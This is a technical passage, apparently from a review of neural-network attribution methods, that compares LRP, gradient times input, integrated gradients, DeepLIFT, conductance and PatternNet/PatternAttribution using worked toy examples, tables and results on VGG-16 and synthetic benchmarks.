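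In the three-neuron network, the whole output of 4 comes from 2·u1, where u1 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), so u1 gets a relevance of 4. The sum inside the ReLU is 4 − 2 = 2. h1 therefore gets 4/2 of u1's relevance, which is 8, and h2 gets −2/2, which is −4. These values equal gradient times activation.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, and Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that the two always match in ReLU networks. The proof goes backwards through the layers. Suppose Rj = aj·∂f/∂aj for every neuron j in some layer, which is true of the output neuron because its relevance is f and ∂f/∂f = 1. Substituting this into the z-rule gives

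Ri = ai · Σj wij·(aj/zj)·∂f/∂aj

The ratio aj/zj is 1 when ReLU j is on, because aj = zj, and 0 when it is off, because aj = 0. The ratio therefore equals the slope of the ReLU, so the sum is the chain rule for ∂f/∂ai, and Ri = ai·∂f/∂ai. This also holds for max-pooling, because the gradient, like the relevance, goes entirely to the input that the unit copied.

The LRP relevance of a hidden neuron in such a network is therefore its gradient times its activation. In *Not Just a Black Box*, this equality requires the denominators to include the biases, as in the formula above, but it doesn't require a bias-free network. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence by comparing how the two methods distribute the terms of a Taylor expansion. An experiment that compares the z-rule with gradient times input on a ReLU network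 is thus testing the same method twice. The equality doesn't extend to other LRP rules, such as those that keep only positive shares.

The z-rule and gradient times activation can still differ numerically. If we change h2 to 1.99, the sum inside u1 is 0.02 and f is 0.04. The z-rule then multiplies h1's share, 4/0.02 = 200, by a relevance of 0.04, which again gives 8. To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, practitioners add a small constant ε to the absolute value of each denominator. With ε = 0.01 at both layers, h1's relevance falls from 8 to about 4.3. Gradient times activation needs no division, so it still gives 8.

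Because of this equivalence, the z-rule also has the problem of distractors. Kindermans and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that the z-rule treats the whole input as signal, so its attributions include the distractor, as the weight-activation product did in the two-input example. In the 2016 experiment on handwritten digits, the z-rule's heat maps were crisp on clean images and got worse as noise increased. They were crisp partly because the background pixels were zero, which forces their product to zero. The experiment compared heat maps by eye and used a network with one hidden layer, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

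### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with the fact that a gradient describes only one point. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

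IGi = (xi − x′i) · (average of ∂f/∂xi along the line)

In practice, we take m evenly spaced points on the line, compute the gradient at each, average them and multiply by the change in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because, by the chain rule, f changes at the rate Σi (xi − x′i)·∂f/∂xi as α goes from 0 to 1 along the line, and integrating this rate gives the total change in f.

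In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, the points on the line from the baseline to the input x are αx. Multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every neuron's weighted sum by α, so no ReLU turns on or off and the gradient is the same all along the line. The average gradient is therefore the gradient at x, and integrated gradients equals gradient times input.

Even when these methods agree, their result may not match the effect of removing an input. For example, a bias-free network can compute f = min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At x = (1, 3) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient times input, the z-rule and integrated gradients all give (1, 0). But setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1. Shapley-style attribution, which averages over all orders of adding the inputs, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example and consider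 the choice between (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) somewhat subjective.

Removing x1 lowers the output by 1, removing x2 lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so no pair of attributions can predict all three effects by addition. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing each subset of inputs only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on its task. Their shallow network for classifying the sentiment of film reviews came close to this, and all the methods gave practically the same attributions for it.

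### Saturation

A network saturates when its output has levelled off, as in the first of the two toy cases from Dhamdhere and colleagues. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(h) = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the output rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the function is saturated at h = 2.

| Measure at h = 2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
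| Fall in f when h is zero | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 |

The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2 and integrated gradients gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. With only one input, integrated gradients from zero always equals the effect of setting that input to zero, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output and there is only one attribution.

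LRP's z-rule with biases in the denominators has this failure, although Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that avoid it. The inner ReLU is off, so it receives no relevance. All the relevance stays with the output's bias, and h gets zero.

DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), avoids it by replacing the slope of each nonlinearity with its average slope between the baseline and the actual input. Here the inner sum goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 1/2 and h again gets 1. DeepLIFT doesn't need a series of gradients, and Ancona and colleagues found that its results are usually close to those of integrated gradients.

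Smooth functions saturate too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where setting x to 0 lowers f by about 0.993 but the gradient is about 0.034. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured saturation in *Inception*, a large image classifier, by dimming 30 images. Above 60% of the original brightness, the activation vector of the deepest layer tested was within a cosine distance of 0.01 of its value at full brightness. Most of the change in the vector's direction therefore happens at brightness levels well below that of the original image, but we normally take the gradient at the original image.

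### Biases and the choice of baseline

The saturation example needs its biases. A bias-free network with a single input can't level off between zero and h, since its output is proportional to h. More generally, a ReLU network with biases satisfies

f(x) = Σi xi·∂f/∂xi + Σk bk·∂f/∂bk

so the gradient-times-input values miss the output by whatever the biases contribute.

Two networks that Sundararajan and colleagues compare show how much depends on the treatment of biases:

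F = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

F and G have the same output for every input, and at x = (3, 1) that output is 1.

| Attribution to x1 and x2 | In F | In G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| z-rule, biases in the denominators | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| z-rule, biases left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
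| Fall in output when one input is zero | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

Leaving the biases out of the denominators makes the z-rule's attributions add up to the output, but the attributions then depend on where the network subtracts the 1. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this kind of dependence, arguing that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. They call this requirement implementation invariance.

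In trained image classifiers, biases make a large difference. Hesse and colleagues measured the mean relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients, then trained the same networks without biases:

| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
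| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral. The equality holds where the theorem applies, but it doesn't show whether the methods agree in ordinary networks. Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly, so anyone who wants the methods to agree can train a network without biases.

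Attributions also depend on the baseline. In the saturation example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes h's attribution from 1 to 0. Even for a linear neuron, integrated gradients gives wi·(xi − x′i), so an input equal to its baseline always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, even if the network relies on a dark area.

Gradient times input and the z-rule have no explicit baseline, but Ancona and colleagues note that both implicitly use zero. The meaning of zero depends on how we encode the data. They scaled their handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made zero mid-grey. If we add a constant to an input and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate, the function and its gradient stay the same, but gradient times input changes.

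Sometimes the encoding leaves even the gradient undetermined. Models of DNA often use four inputs for each position, one per base, with exactly one set to 1 and the others to 0. If we add 5 to all four weights and subtract 5 from the bias, the output stays the same for every valid sequence, but the gradient for each of the four inputs is 5 larger. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the average of the four weights from each weight before computing attributions.

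### Other activations, gates, softmax and normalisation

Ancona and colleagues rewrote the z-rule as ordinary backpropagation with one change: it replaces the slope of each nonlinearity g with the ratio g(z)/z. For a ReLU the two are equal. For other activations they can be far apart:

| Nonlinearity | Sum z | Slope | g(z)/z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.01 | 0.25 | about 50 |
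| Softplus, ln(1 + e^z) | 0.01 | 0.50 | about 70 |

For tanh, the ratio of output to input is the average slope between 0 and z, so the z-rule behaves like DeepLIFT with a zero baseline when there are no biases. The sigmoid and softplus are not zero at z = 0, so their ratios grow without bound as z approaches zero. In Ancona and colleagues' tests, the z-rule with a stabilising ε failed to give meaningful attributions for networks that used either function.

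Gates multiply one activation by another, which changes the degree of the function. The product x1·x2, for example, has degree 2. At (3, 4) its output is 12. Gradient times input assigns 12 to each factor, while integrated gradients from zero assigns 6 to each. Setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 12, so gradient times input correctly predicts the effect of removing either factor alone, but its attributions sum to 24, twice the output. DeepLIFT's attributions also stop summing to the change in output when activations multiply, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates.

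The softmax causes saturation and a problem with shared contributions. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.993. The gradient of this probability with respect to the first score, multiplied by that score, is only 0.03, although lowering the score to 0 would cut the probability by 0.49. Using the score instead of the probability avoids the saturation, but a neuron that raises every class score equally then gets a contribution even though it has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues solve this by subtracting the average of a neuron's weights to all the classes from each of its weights.

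Normalisation can make the sum of the products meaningless. Layer normalisation, which many language models use, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations then leaves the normalised values unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the output depends on the activations only through their normalised values, it has degree 0, so the gradient-times-activation scores add up to zero whatever the output is. Integrated gradients from zero can also be inaccurate, because nearly all the change in the output happens very close to the baseline, where evenly spaced points can miss it. Batch normalisation is simpler because, in a trained network, it applies a fixed scale and shift, like a linear layer with a bias.

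### Rescaling a neuron

In the first section, we multiplied a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divided its outgoing weights by ten, which left the network's function unchanged. Any positive number c works in place of ten, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Some measures of the neuron change with c and others don't:

| Quantity | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|
| Activation | Multiplied by c |
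| Incoming weights | Multiplied by c |
| Outgoing weights | Divided by c |
| Gradient of f with respect to the activation | Divided by c |
| The neuron's pattern | Divided by c |
| Gradient times activation | Unchanged |
| Activation times outgoing weight | Unchanged |
| Incoming weight times pattern | Unchanged |
| Effect of ablation with zero or the mean | Unchanged |

The pattern shrinks because it gives the change in the inputs per unit of output. In the formula from the previous section, a = Cov(x)w / (w′Cov(x)w), replacing w by c·w multiplies the numerator by c and the denominator by c², so the pattern is divided by c and weight times pattern stays the same. The opposite happens in the next layer, where a neuron's pattern entry for the rescaled neuron is multiplied by c and the weight on that connection is divided by c.

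We can choose c to move any active neuron to the top or bottom of a ranking by activation without changing the function the network computes. The same is true of rankings by outgoing weight or gradient, if these are not zero. A ranking by any one of these factors therefore depends partly on a scale that the function doesn't determine.

The factors can still be useful in a trained network, because training settles on a scale. For example, if training penalises the sum of squared weights, the penalty is smallest when c makes the norm of the neuron's incoming weights (including the bias, if it is penalised) equal to the norm of its outgoing weights. But then the ranking reflects the training procedure as well as the function the network computes. One neuron's activations on two inputs can be compared safely, since c cancels in their ratio. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation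 over a dataset also removes c.

The argument is exact for ReLUs and leaky ReLUs but not for sigmoids or other curved activations. If a neuron's output is a gate times a linear term, we can still rescale the linear term and compensate in the outgoing weights. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. For example, activation times outgoing weight passes it but leaves out everything that happens after the next layer.

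### Conductance

Integrated gradients divides the output among the inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden neurons with a measure they call conductance, the part of the attribution that flows through a given neuron. For a neuron with activation y, the conductance of input i through that neuron is

(xi − x′i) · (average of ∂f/∂y · ∂y/∂xi along the line from x′ to x)

Summing this over all the inputs gives the neuron's total conductance, which measures how much the neuron matters to f. The separate terms show which inputs affect f through the neuron, so conductance covers both meanings of relevance.

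Computing it from this definition was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. As α goes from 0 to 1, input i changes at the constant rate xi − x′i. By the chain rule, the sum over i of (xi − x′i)·∂y/∂xi is the rate at which y itself changes, dy/dα. Therefore

total conductance = ∫ (∂f/∂y)·(dy/dα) dα

which is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer. In practice, we move from the baseline to the input in small steps, multiply the gradient with respect to y by the change in y at each step, and add up the results. The scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), if no connection bypasses the layer.

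The path matters because the hidden activations may not move in a straight line even though the input does. In network G above, the two inner neurons are p = ReLU(x1 − 1) and q = ReLU(x2). At x = (3, 1), their activations are 2 and 1, and the output is ReLU(p − q) = 1. As the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), p stays at zero for the first third of the path, and p − q becomes positive only after the halfway point. In the second half, p rises by 1.5 and q by 0.5.

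| Measure | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients on a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) in the hidden layer | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | −1 |
| Average gradient along the input's path | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fall in output when the neuron is zero | 1 | −1 |

The average gradient in the fourth row is called internal influence. It fails the rescaling test because it shrinks by a factor of c when the activation grows by a factor of c, whereas conductance stays the same.

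Conductance can also credit a neuron for being off. In the saturation example, u = ReLU(1 − h) falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at h = 2, which raises the output. At h = 2, the neuron's activation, gradient times activation and zero-ablation score are all 0, but its conductance is (−1) × (0 − 1) = 1.

If a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero, every activation grows in proportion to α and every gradient stays constant. Conductance then equals gradient times activation, which also equals the neuron's relevance under the z-rule. With biases, conductance can be larger or smaller than gradient times activation. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 throughout the path and an outgoing weight of 2 to a linear output contributes 10 to that output. Its gradient times activation is also 10, but its conductance is zero because its activation never changes.

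## Learning the signal: PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Gradient times input and the z-rule treat everything a neuron receives as signal, so their attributions include the distractor. Haufe and colleagues avoided this for linear classifiers by estimating the signal from data. Kindermans and colleagues extended that approach to deep networks in the 2017 paper that contains the two-input example, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018.

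PatternNet estimates the signal, which is the part of an image that a neuron detected. PatternAttribution estimates how much each input contributes to the neuron's output through that signal. Of the two, only PatternAttribution measures the relevance of inputs. In both methods, the neuron is usually the output neuron for one class.

### Scoring an estimate of the signal

We can compare an estimated signal with the true one when the data is synthetic, but the true signal is unknown for a hidden neuron in a trained network. An estimate S(x) should at least reproduce the output, so that w·S(x) = y, but infinitely many estimates do this, including u·y/(w·u) for any direction u with w·u ≠ 0.

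Kindermans and colleagues therefore examine the residual, x − S(x), which should contain only distractor. If some weighted sum of the residual's entries still correlates with y, the estimate has missed part of the signal. Their score is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

A score of 1 means that no linear readout v recovers anything about y from the residual, and a score of 0 means that some readout recovers y perfectly. Least-squares regression of y on the residual gives the best v.

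They consider four estimators. The last column gives each one's score in the two-input example, where x1 = y + e, x2 = e, the weights are (1, −1), and y and e have variance 1.

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Attribution to input i of a linear neuron | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | x | wi·xi | No residual to test |
| Weight direction | w·y/(w′w) | wi²·y/(w′w) | 0.55 |
| Linear pattern | a·y, where a = cov[x, y]/var[y] | wi·ai·y | 1 |
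| Two-component pattern | a₊·y if y > 0, a₋·y otherwise | wi·a₊i·y if y > 0 | 1 |

The weight direction gives an estimated signal of (0.5y, −0.5y), so both entries of the residual are e + 0.5y. Each entry has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so ρ is 0.55.

A poorly chosen direction can do far worse. With u = (1, 0.9), w·u is only 0.1, so the estimated signal is (10y, 9y). The residual is e − 9y in both entries, and ρ is below 0.01. In a layer with thousands of inputs, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the weights, so they give similarly poor estimates.

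### Two patterns for a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its sum y is negative, so its weights need to cancel the distractor only on inputs where y is positive. The signal and distractor may be quite different on the other inputs, and a single pattern estimated from all inputs mixes the two cases.

For example, suppose a neuron with weights (1, −1) has a sum y that is equally often 3, 1, −1 and −3. The input is (y, 0) + e·(1, 1) when y is positive and (0, −y) + e·(1, 1) when y is negative. The distractor is e·(1, 1), where the noise e is independent of y and has mean 0 and variance 1. The linear pattern is (0.5, −0.5), so it assigns half the credit to x2 even when the neuron fires and x2 contains only noise. The correct pattern is (1, 0) when the neuron fires and (0, −1) when it does not.

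To find the two patterns, Kindermans and colleagues split the covariance according to the sign of y. Let π₊ be the share of inputs with y > 0, and let E₊ and E₋ be averages over the inputs with positive y and over the rest. Then

cov[x, y] = π₊(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) + (1 − π₊)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]·E[y])

The residual has no covariance with y if cov[S(x), y] = cov[x, y]. The covariance of S(x) splits in the same way, and Kindermans and colleagues require the positive and negative parts to match separately. Where y is positive, S(x) = a₊·y, so

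E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y] = a₊·(E₊[y²] − E₊[y]·E[y])

Because w·x = y, the bracket on the right is the dot product of w with the left side. Therefore

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]))

The formula for a₋ is the same with E₋ in place of E₊. In the example, E[y] = 0 and E₊[xy] = (5, 0), so a₊ = (1, 0).

Because E[y] is the average over all inputs, not just those where the neuron fires, a₊ depends on the average firing input as well as the slope of a regression on the firing inputs. If we add a third input that always equals 5 and has a weight of zero, its entry in a₊ is 2, although a constant contains no information about y. The linear pattern correctly gives it zero. PatternAttribution would also give it zero, because it multiplies the pattern by the weight, but PatternNet would not. The bias is also a constant input, and Kindermans and colleagues set its contribution to zero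 by hand, reasoning that it doesn't vary with the output.

### The two backward passes

Once we have a pattern for every neuron, PatternNet needs one forward and one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the input. Record which ReLUs are on and which input each max-pooling unit copies.
2. Start the backward pass with the chosen output neuron's value, and zero for the other output neurons.
3. Work down one layer at a time. Set the value at every ReLU that is off to zero. Each remaining neuron j sends a₊ij times its value to its input i, and each input adds up what it receives. A max-pooling unit sends its whole value to the input it copied.
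4. Read the estimated signal at the network's input, where it can be displayed as a colour image.

PatternAttribution follows the same steps but uses wij·a₊ij instead of a₊ij. Its result is a heat map of contributions.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution are both ordinary backpropagation with different numbers in place of the weights, so they are easy to program. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) implements PatternAttribution as a short extension of PatternNet that multiplies the stored patterns by the weights. The paper uses the iNNvestigate software library, in which we fit the method to training data and then apply it to individual inputs. The negative patterns a₋ affect only the score ρ. The backward pass through ReLU neurons doesn't use them, because a neuron that is off sends nothing back.

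Because w·a₊ = 1, each neuron's shares add up to its value, but the final heat map may not add up to the network's output. The shares don't depend on the activations of the current input, so a neuron can pass part of its value to an inactive neuron, whose ReLU then discards it. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the second goes to an inactive neuron, only 0.7 of the value continues. The z-rule avoids this loss because it always gives inactive neurons a share of zero. In their 2016 work on noise, Kindermans and colleagues tried a learned rule that also avoids it, by using only the active inputs and rescaling their shares.

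The fixed shares also mean that two images get heat maps that differ only in scale if they switch on the same ReLUs and make the pooling units copy the same inputs. The output value sets the scale.

### Root points and distractors

PatternAttribution is an extension of deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, developed to give LRP rules a theoretical basis. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slope at a chosen point. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this to one neuron at a time, at a root point x₀ where the neuron's sum is zero. Then

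y = w·(x − x₀)

and input i's share of y is wi·(xi − x₀i). Everything in x₀ drops out of the attribution, so choosing a root point amounts to estimating the distractor, and x − x₀ is the estimated signal. For a neuron without a bias, the main rules correspond to these choices:

| Rule | Root point | Estimated signal |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0 | The whole input |
| w²-rule | The nearest point where y = 0 | A vector along the weights |
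| z⁺-rule, for inputs that are never negative | x with all positively weighted inputs shrunk by the same factor until y = 0 | What the shrinking removed |
| PatternAttribution | x − a₊·y | A vector along the pattern |

The z⁺-rule sometimes finds the true signal without using any data. For the input (2.5, 2) in the two-input example, it reduces x1 to 2, so the root point is (2, 2), which is the distractor. But if the distractor lies along (−1, 1), the weights are (1, 1). With y = 3 and e = 2, the input is (1, 2), and the z⁺-rule gives x2 two-thirds of the credit although x2 contains no signal.

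Montavon and colleagues required attributions to be non-negative and to add up to the output. They prove that the w²-rule and z⁺-rule meet both requirements in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons whose biases are zero or negative. They also note that these requirements can't identify the right attribution, since a method that assigns the whole output to the first pixel of every image satisfies both. PatternAttribution doesn't always meet the first requirement, because a weight and its pattern entry can have opposite signs.

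*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) proves that deep Taylor decomposition can produce any attribution if root points may depend on a layer's input. PatternAttribution's root points do depend on the input, so deep Taylor decomposition alone doesn't justify them. They have to be justified by how well the patterns capture the signal.

### Scoring the neurons of VGG-16

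To test this, Kindermans and colleagues used a trained VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the previous layer and shares its weights with neurons at other positions, while each neuron in a dense layer receives input from the whole previous layer.

Kindermans et al. fitted the patterns on the first half of the ImageNet training set and the readouts v on the second half, then computed ρ on the 50,000 validation images. They compared the weight direction, the linear pattern and the two-component pattern with random directions.

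Random directions removed almost none of the correlation between the residual and the output. The weight direction did clearly better than random in the first layer, but only slightly better in the higher layers. The learned patterns did far better than either throughout the network. The linear and two-component patterns were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers, while the two-component pattern was best in the dense layers.

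Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, compared with several days to train the network. The readouts, which are needed only to compute ρ, took about 24 hours per estimator on one GPU. Once the patterns are fitted, an explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### What the scores can establish

The learned patterns' high scores are expected, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by setting the covariance between the residual and y to zero. Evaluating them on validation images only tests whether this property holds for new data.

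The low scores of the weight direction are more informative because the test did not guarantee them. The weight direction leaves no covariance with y only if the weights are an eigenvector of the input covariance, which is also the condition for the weights and the pattern to agree. The low scores therefore show that this condition generally fails in the higher layers of VGG-16, so the problem with interpreting weights also occurs outside toy examples.

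However, ρ doesn't measure how large the failure is. Suppose we add a third input, x3 = 0.01·y, with a weight of zero, to the two-input example. The true signal is then (1, 0, 0.01)·y. An estimate of (1, 0, 0)·y captures nearly all of it, but ρ is 0 because a readout of x3 alone recovers y perfectly from the residual. Weight directions may therefore be much closer to the true signal than random directions are, even if their scores are similar.

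The advantage of the two-component pattern in the dense layers is harder to interpret. Kindermans and colleagues attribute it to the ReLU. Their explanation can hold if the score uses only firing inputs or the output after the ReLU. If y is the sum before the ReLU and the score includes all inputs, the linear pattern's residual has zero covariance with y on the data used to fit it, so any difference in ρ must come from estimation error or from measuring ρ on different data. In the example with four values of y, the linear pattern's residual is e + |y|/2 in both entries, which is uncorrelated with y over all inputs but has a correlation of 0.45 with y among firing inputs.

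In the same example, the residual contains information about the size of y, which the score over all inputs does not detect because it uses a linear readout.

An estimate can also get a high score while including the distractor. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt, 2018) considers the estimate s + m·d, which adds m times the distractor d to the true signal s. Its residual is (1 − m)·d, so no readout can recover y from it. For the input (2.5, 2), setting m = 10 gives an estimated signal of (20.5, 20) and attributions of 20.5 and −20. These still add up to the output of 0.5, and the estimate gets the best possible score.

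Harbecke and colleagues suggest an additional term that rewards estimates from which a readout can recover y:

ρ′(S) = max over v of corr(w·x, v·S(x)) − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

They did not test this criterion, and it doesn't solve the problem they raise. If an estimate satisfies w·S(x) = y, the weights themselves recover y perfectly from it, so the first term is always 1 and ρ′ equals ρ. The linear pattern excludes the distractor because the estimated signal is required to be a fixed vector times y, which can't vary when only the distractor changes.

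The score also applies to one neuron at a time, so good scores don't guarantee a good explanation of the whole network. When Kindermans and colleagues deleted image patches in order of relevance, the two-component pattern did best but the linear pattern did worse than the weight direction.

### Neurons that share a signal

PatternNet adds up the estimated signals of separate neurons, which can count the same signal more than once. Suppose one neuron has weights (1, −1) and another has weights (1, 0), and both receive the inputs from the two-input example. Estimated separately, their patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). For the input (2.5, 2), the neurons output 0.5 and 2.5, so their estimated signals add up to (3, 1.25), whose first component is larger than the input's. If we estimate the patterns jointly, as Haufe and colleagues do for several outputs, they are (0, −1) and (1, 1), and the estimated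 signals add up to the input, (2.5, 2).

Neurons in the same layer also tend to have similar patterns. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain this from the formula a = Cov(x)w / (w′Cov(x)w). Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most, and computing a pattern multiplies the weights by this matrix once. In the two-input example, the cosine with that direction is 0.23 for the weights (1, −1) and 0.85 for the pattern (1, 0).

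Sixt and colleagues checked this in VGG-16 by collecting each layer's patterns into a matrix. In almost every layer, the matrix's largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, so a single direction dominates the patterns. The more of these matrices PatternNet multiplies together, the less its result depends on where the backward pass started. They note that this may be desirable for recovering one signal direction, but it is a problem for explaining why the network chose one class over another. PatternAttribution also lost information about the later layers, though more slowly, and largely failed Sixt and colleagues' test with randomised weights.

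The patterns also depend on the dataset. If new images contain a different distractor, or the same one mixed with the signal differently, patterns learned from the old data may point in the wrong direction even though the network's weights haven't changed.

### Text, integrated gradients and later use

Kindermans and colleagues derived their methods for linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, and left out the final softmax. Networks with the same components can also process text. Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to a convolutional network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The network had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.875. They summed the attributions over the numbers that represent each word. The attributions were large for word pairs with clear sentiment and small for uninformative words.

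They judged these results by eye, so the experiment shows that the method can be applied to text but not that its attributions are correct. No word was highlighted on its own, probably because the network's filters process words in pairs.

*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) combines PatternAttribution with integrated gradients to deal with saturation. It uses the saturation example from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − z), but hides z in two inputs, one of which contains only noise. On the plateau, PatternAttribution gives both inputs zero, while integrated gradients credits both. The combined method replaces the ordinary gradient in integrated gradients with PatternAttribution's modified gradient. On the plateau, it credits the signal input and gives almost no credit to the noise input.

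The combined method doesn't fully remove the distractor, though. For a linear neuron, it multiplies each integrated-gradients attribution by its pattern entry. In the two-input example, the input (2.5, 2) has integrated-gradients attributions of 2.5 and −2 from a zero baseline. Multiplying them by the pattern (1, 0) gives 2.5 and 0. The zero for the noise input is correct, but x1 contains only 0.5 of signal, and the total attribution is five times the output. PatternAttribution gives the correct 0.5 and 0.

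PatternNet and PatternAttribution are harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind most current language models. Attention layers compute new weights for combining activations on every input, so there is no fixed weight vector w to pair with a fixed pattern. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions that don't switch off completely when the sum is negative. We could still fit patterns for the ordinary linear layers, but a backward pass through the whole network would require new rules for the other components. Alber notes that even newer image classifiers may contain types of layer that need their own backward rules.

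PatternNet and PatternAttribution were inspired by work on brain recordings, and *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of such recordings in autism, includes both among its methods. More recent papers, including *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) and *Playing the network backward* (2026), still cite Kindermans and colleagues, but a citation doesn't show that anyone still uses the methods.

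The linear pattern is still in use. The 2026 studies of concept directions by Fel and colleagues and by Mehrafarin and Konstas use differences between group means, which are patterns for a yes-or-no label. PatternLocal, a method covered in the next section, applies the linear pattern to local linear approximations of nonlinear models.

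## Tests on synthetic data with known relevant features

Kindermans and colleagues had to score their patterns indirectly because nobody knows exactly which pixels carry the signal in a photograph. With synthetic images, the experimenter knows which pixels carry it. Experimenters usually draw a shape that depends on the class, add noise that doesn't, train a classifier, and check how much of each heat map falls on the shape. These tests concern the relevance of inputs to the output, not that of hidden neurons.

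Pixels just outside the shape become suppressors when the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, but not when it is independent in each pixel.

### A linear test

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) reused the 8-by-8 layout from the simulation by Haufe and colleagues. The right half of each image contains no signal, so any importance assigned there is a false positive. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

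The maps were scored in two ways, both ignoring the signs of the relevance values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. The other score is the share of signal pixels among those above a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the irrelevant pixels. Missing some signal pixels barely lowers this score, since a classifier may not need all of them.

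With no signal in the data, every method scored at chance. At the strongest signal, maps averaged over many images gave this order:

- The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score.
- LRP and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well.
- LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs around one input, levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6.

On single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution again performed best, followed by the gradient. LRP performed moderately well, and deep Taylor decomposition's results varied a lot. The gradient probably beat LRP because LRP's z-rule map also includes each image's distractor. LRP gave the distractor-only corner more importance than the signal-only corner.

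This test suits the pattern methods very well. For a linear classifier, PatternNet's map is one fixed pattern multiplied by the output. Wilming and colleagues noticed that its maps for single images looked like the average map and barely like the images. This isn't a problem when the signal is in the same place in every image.

### XAI-TRIS

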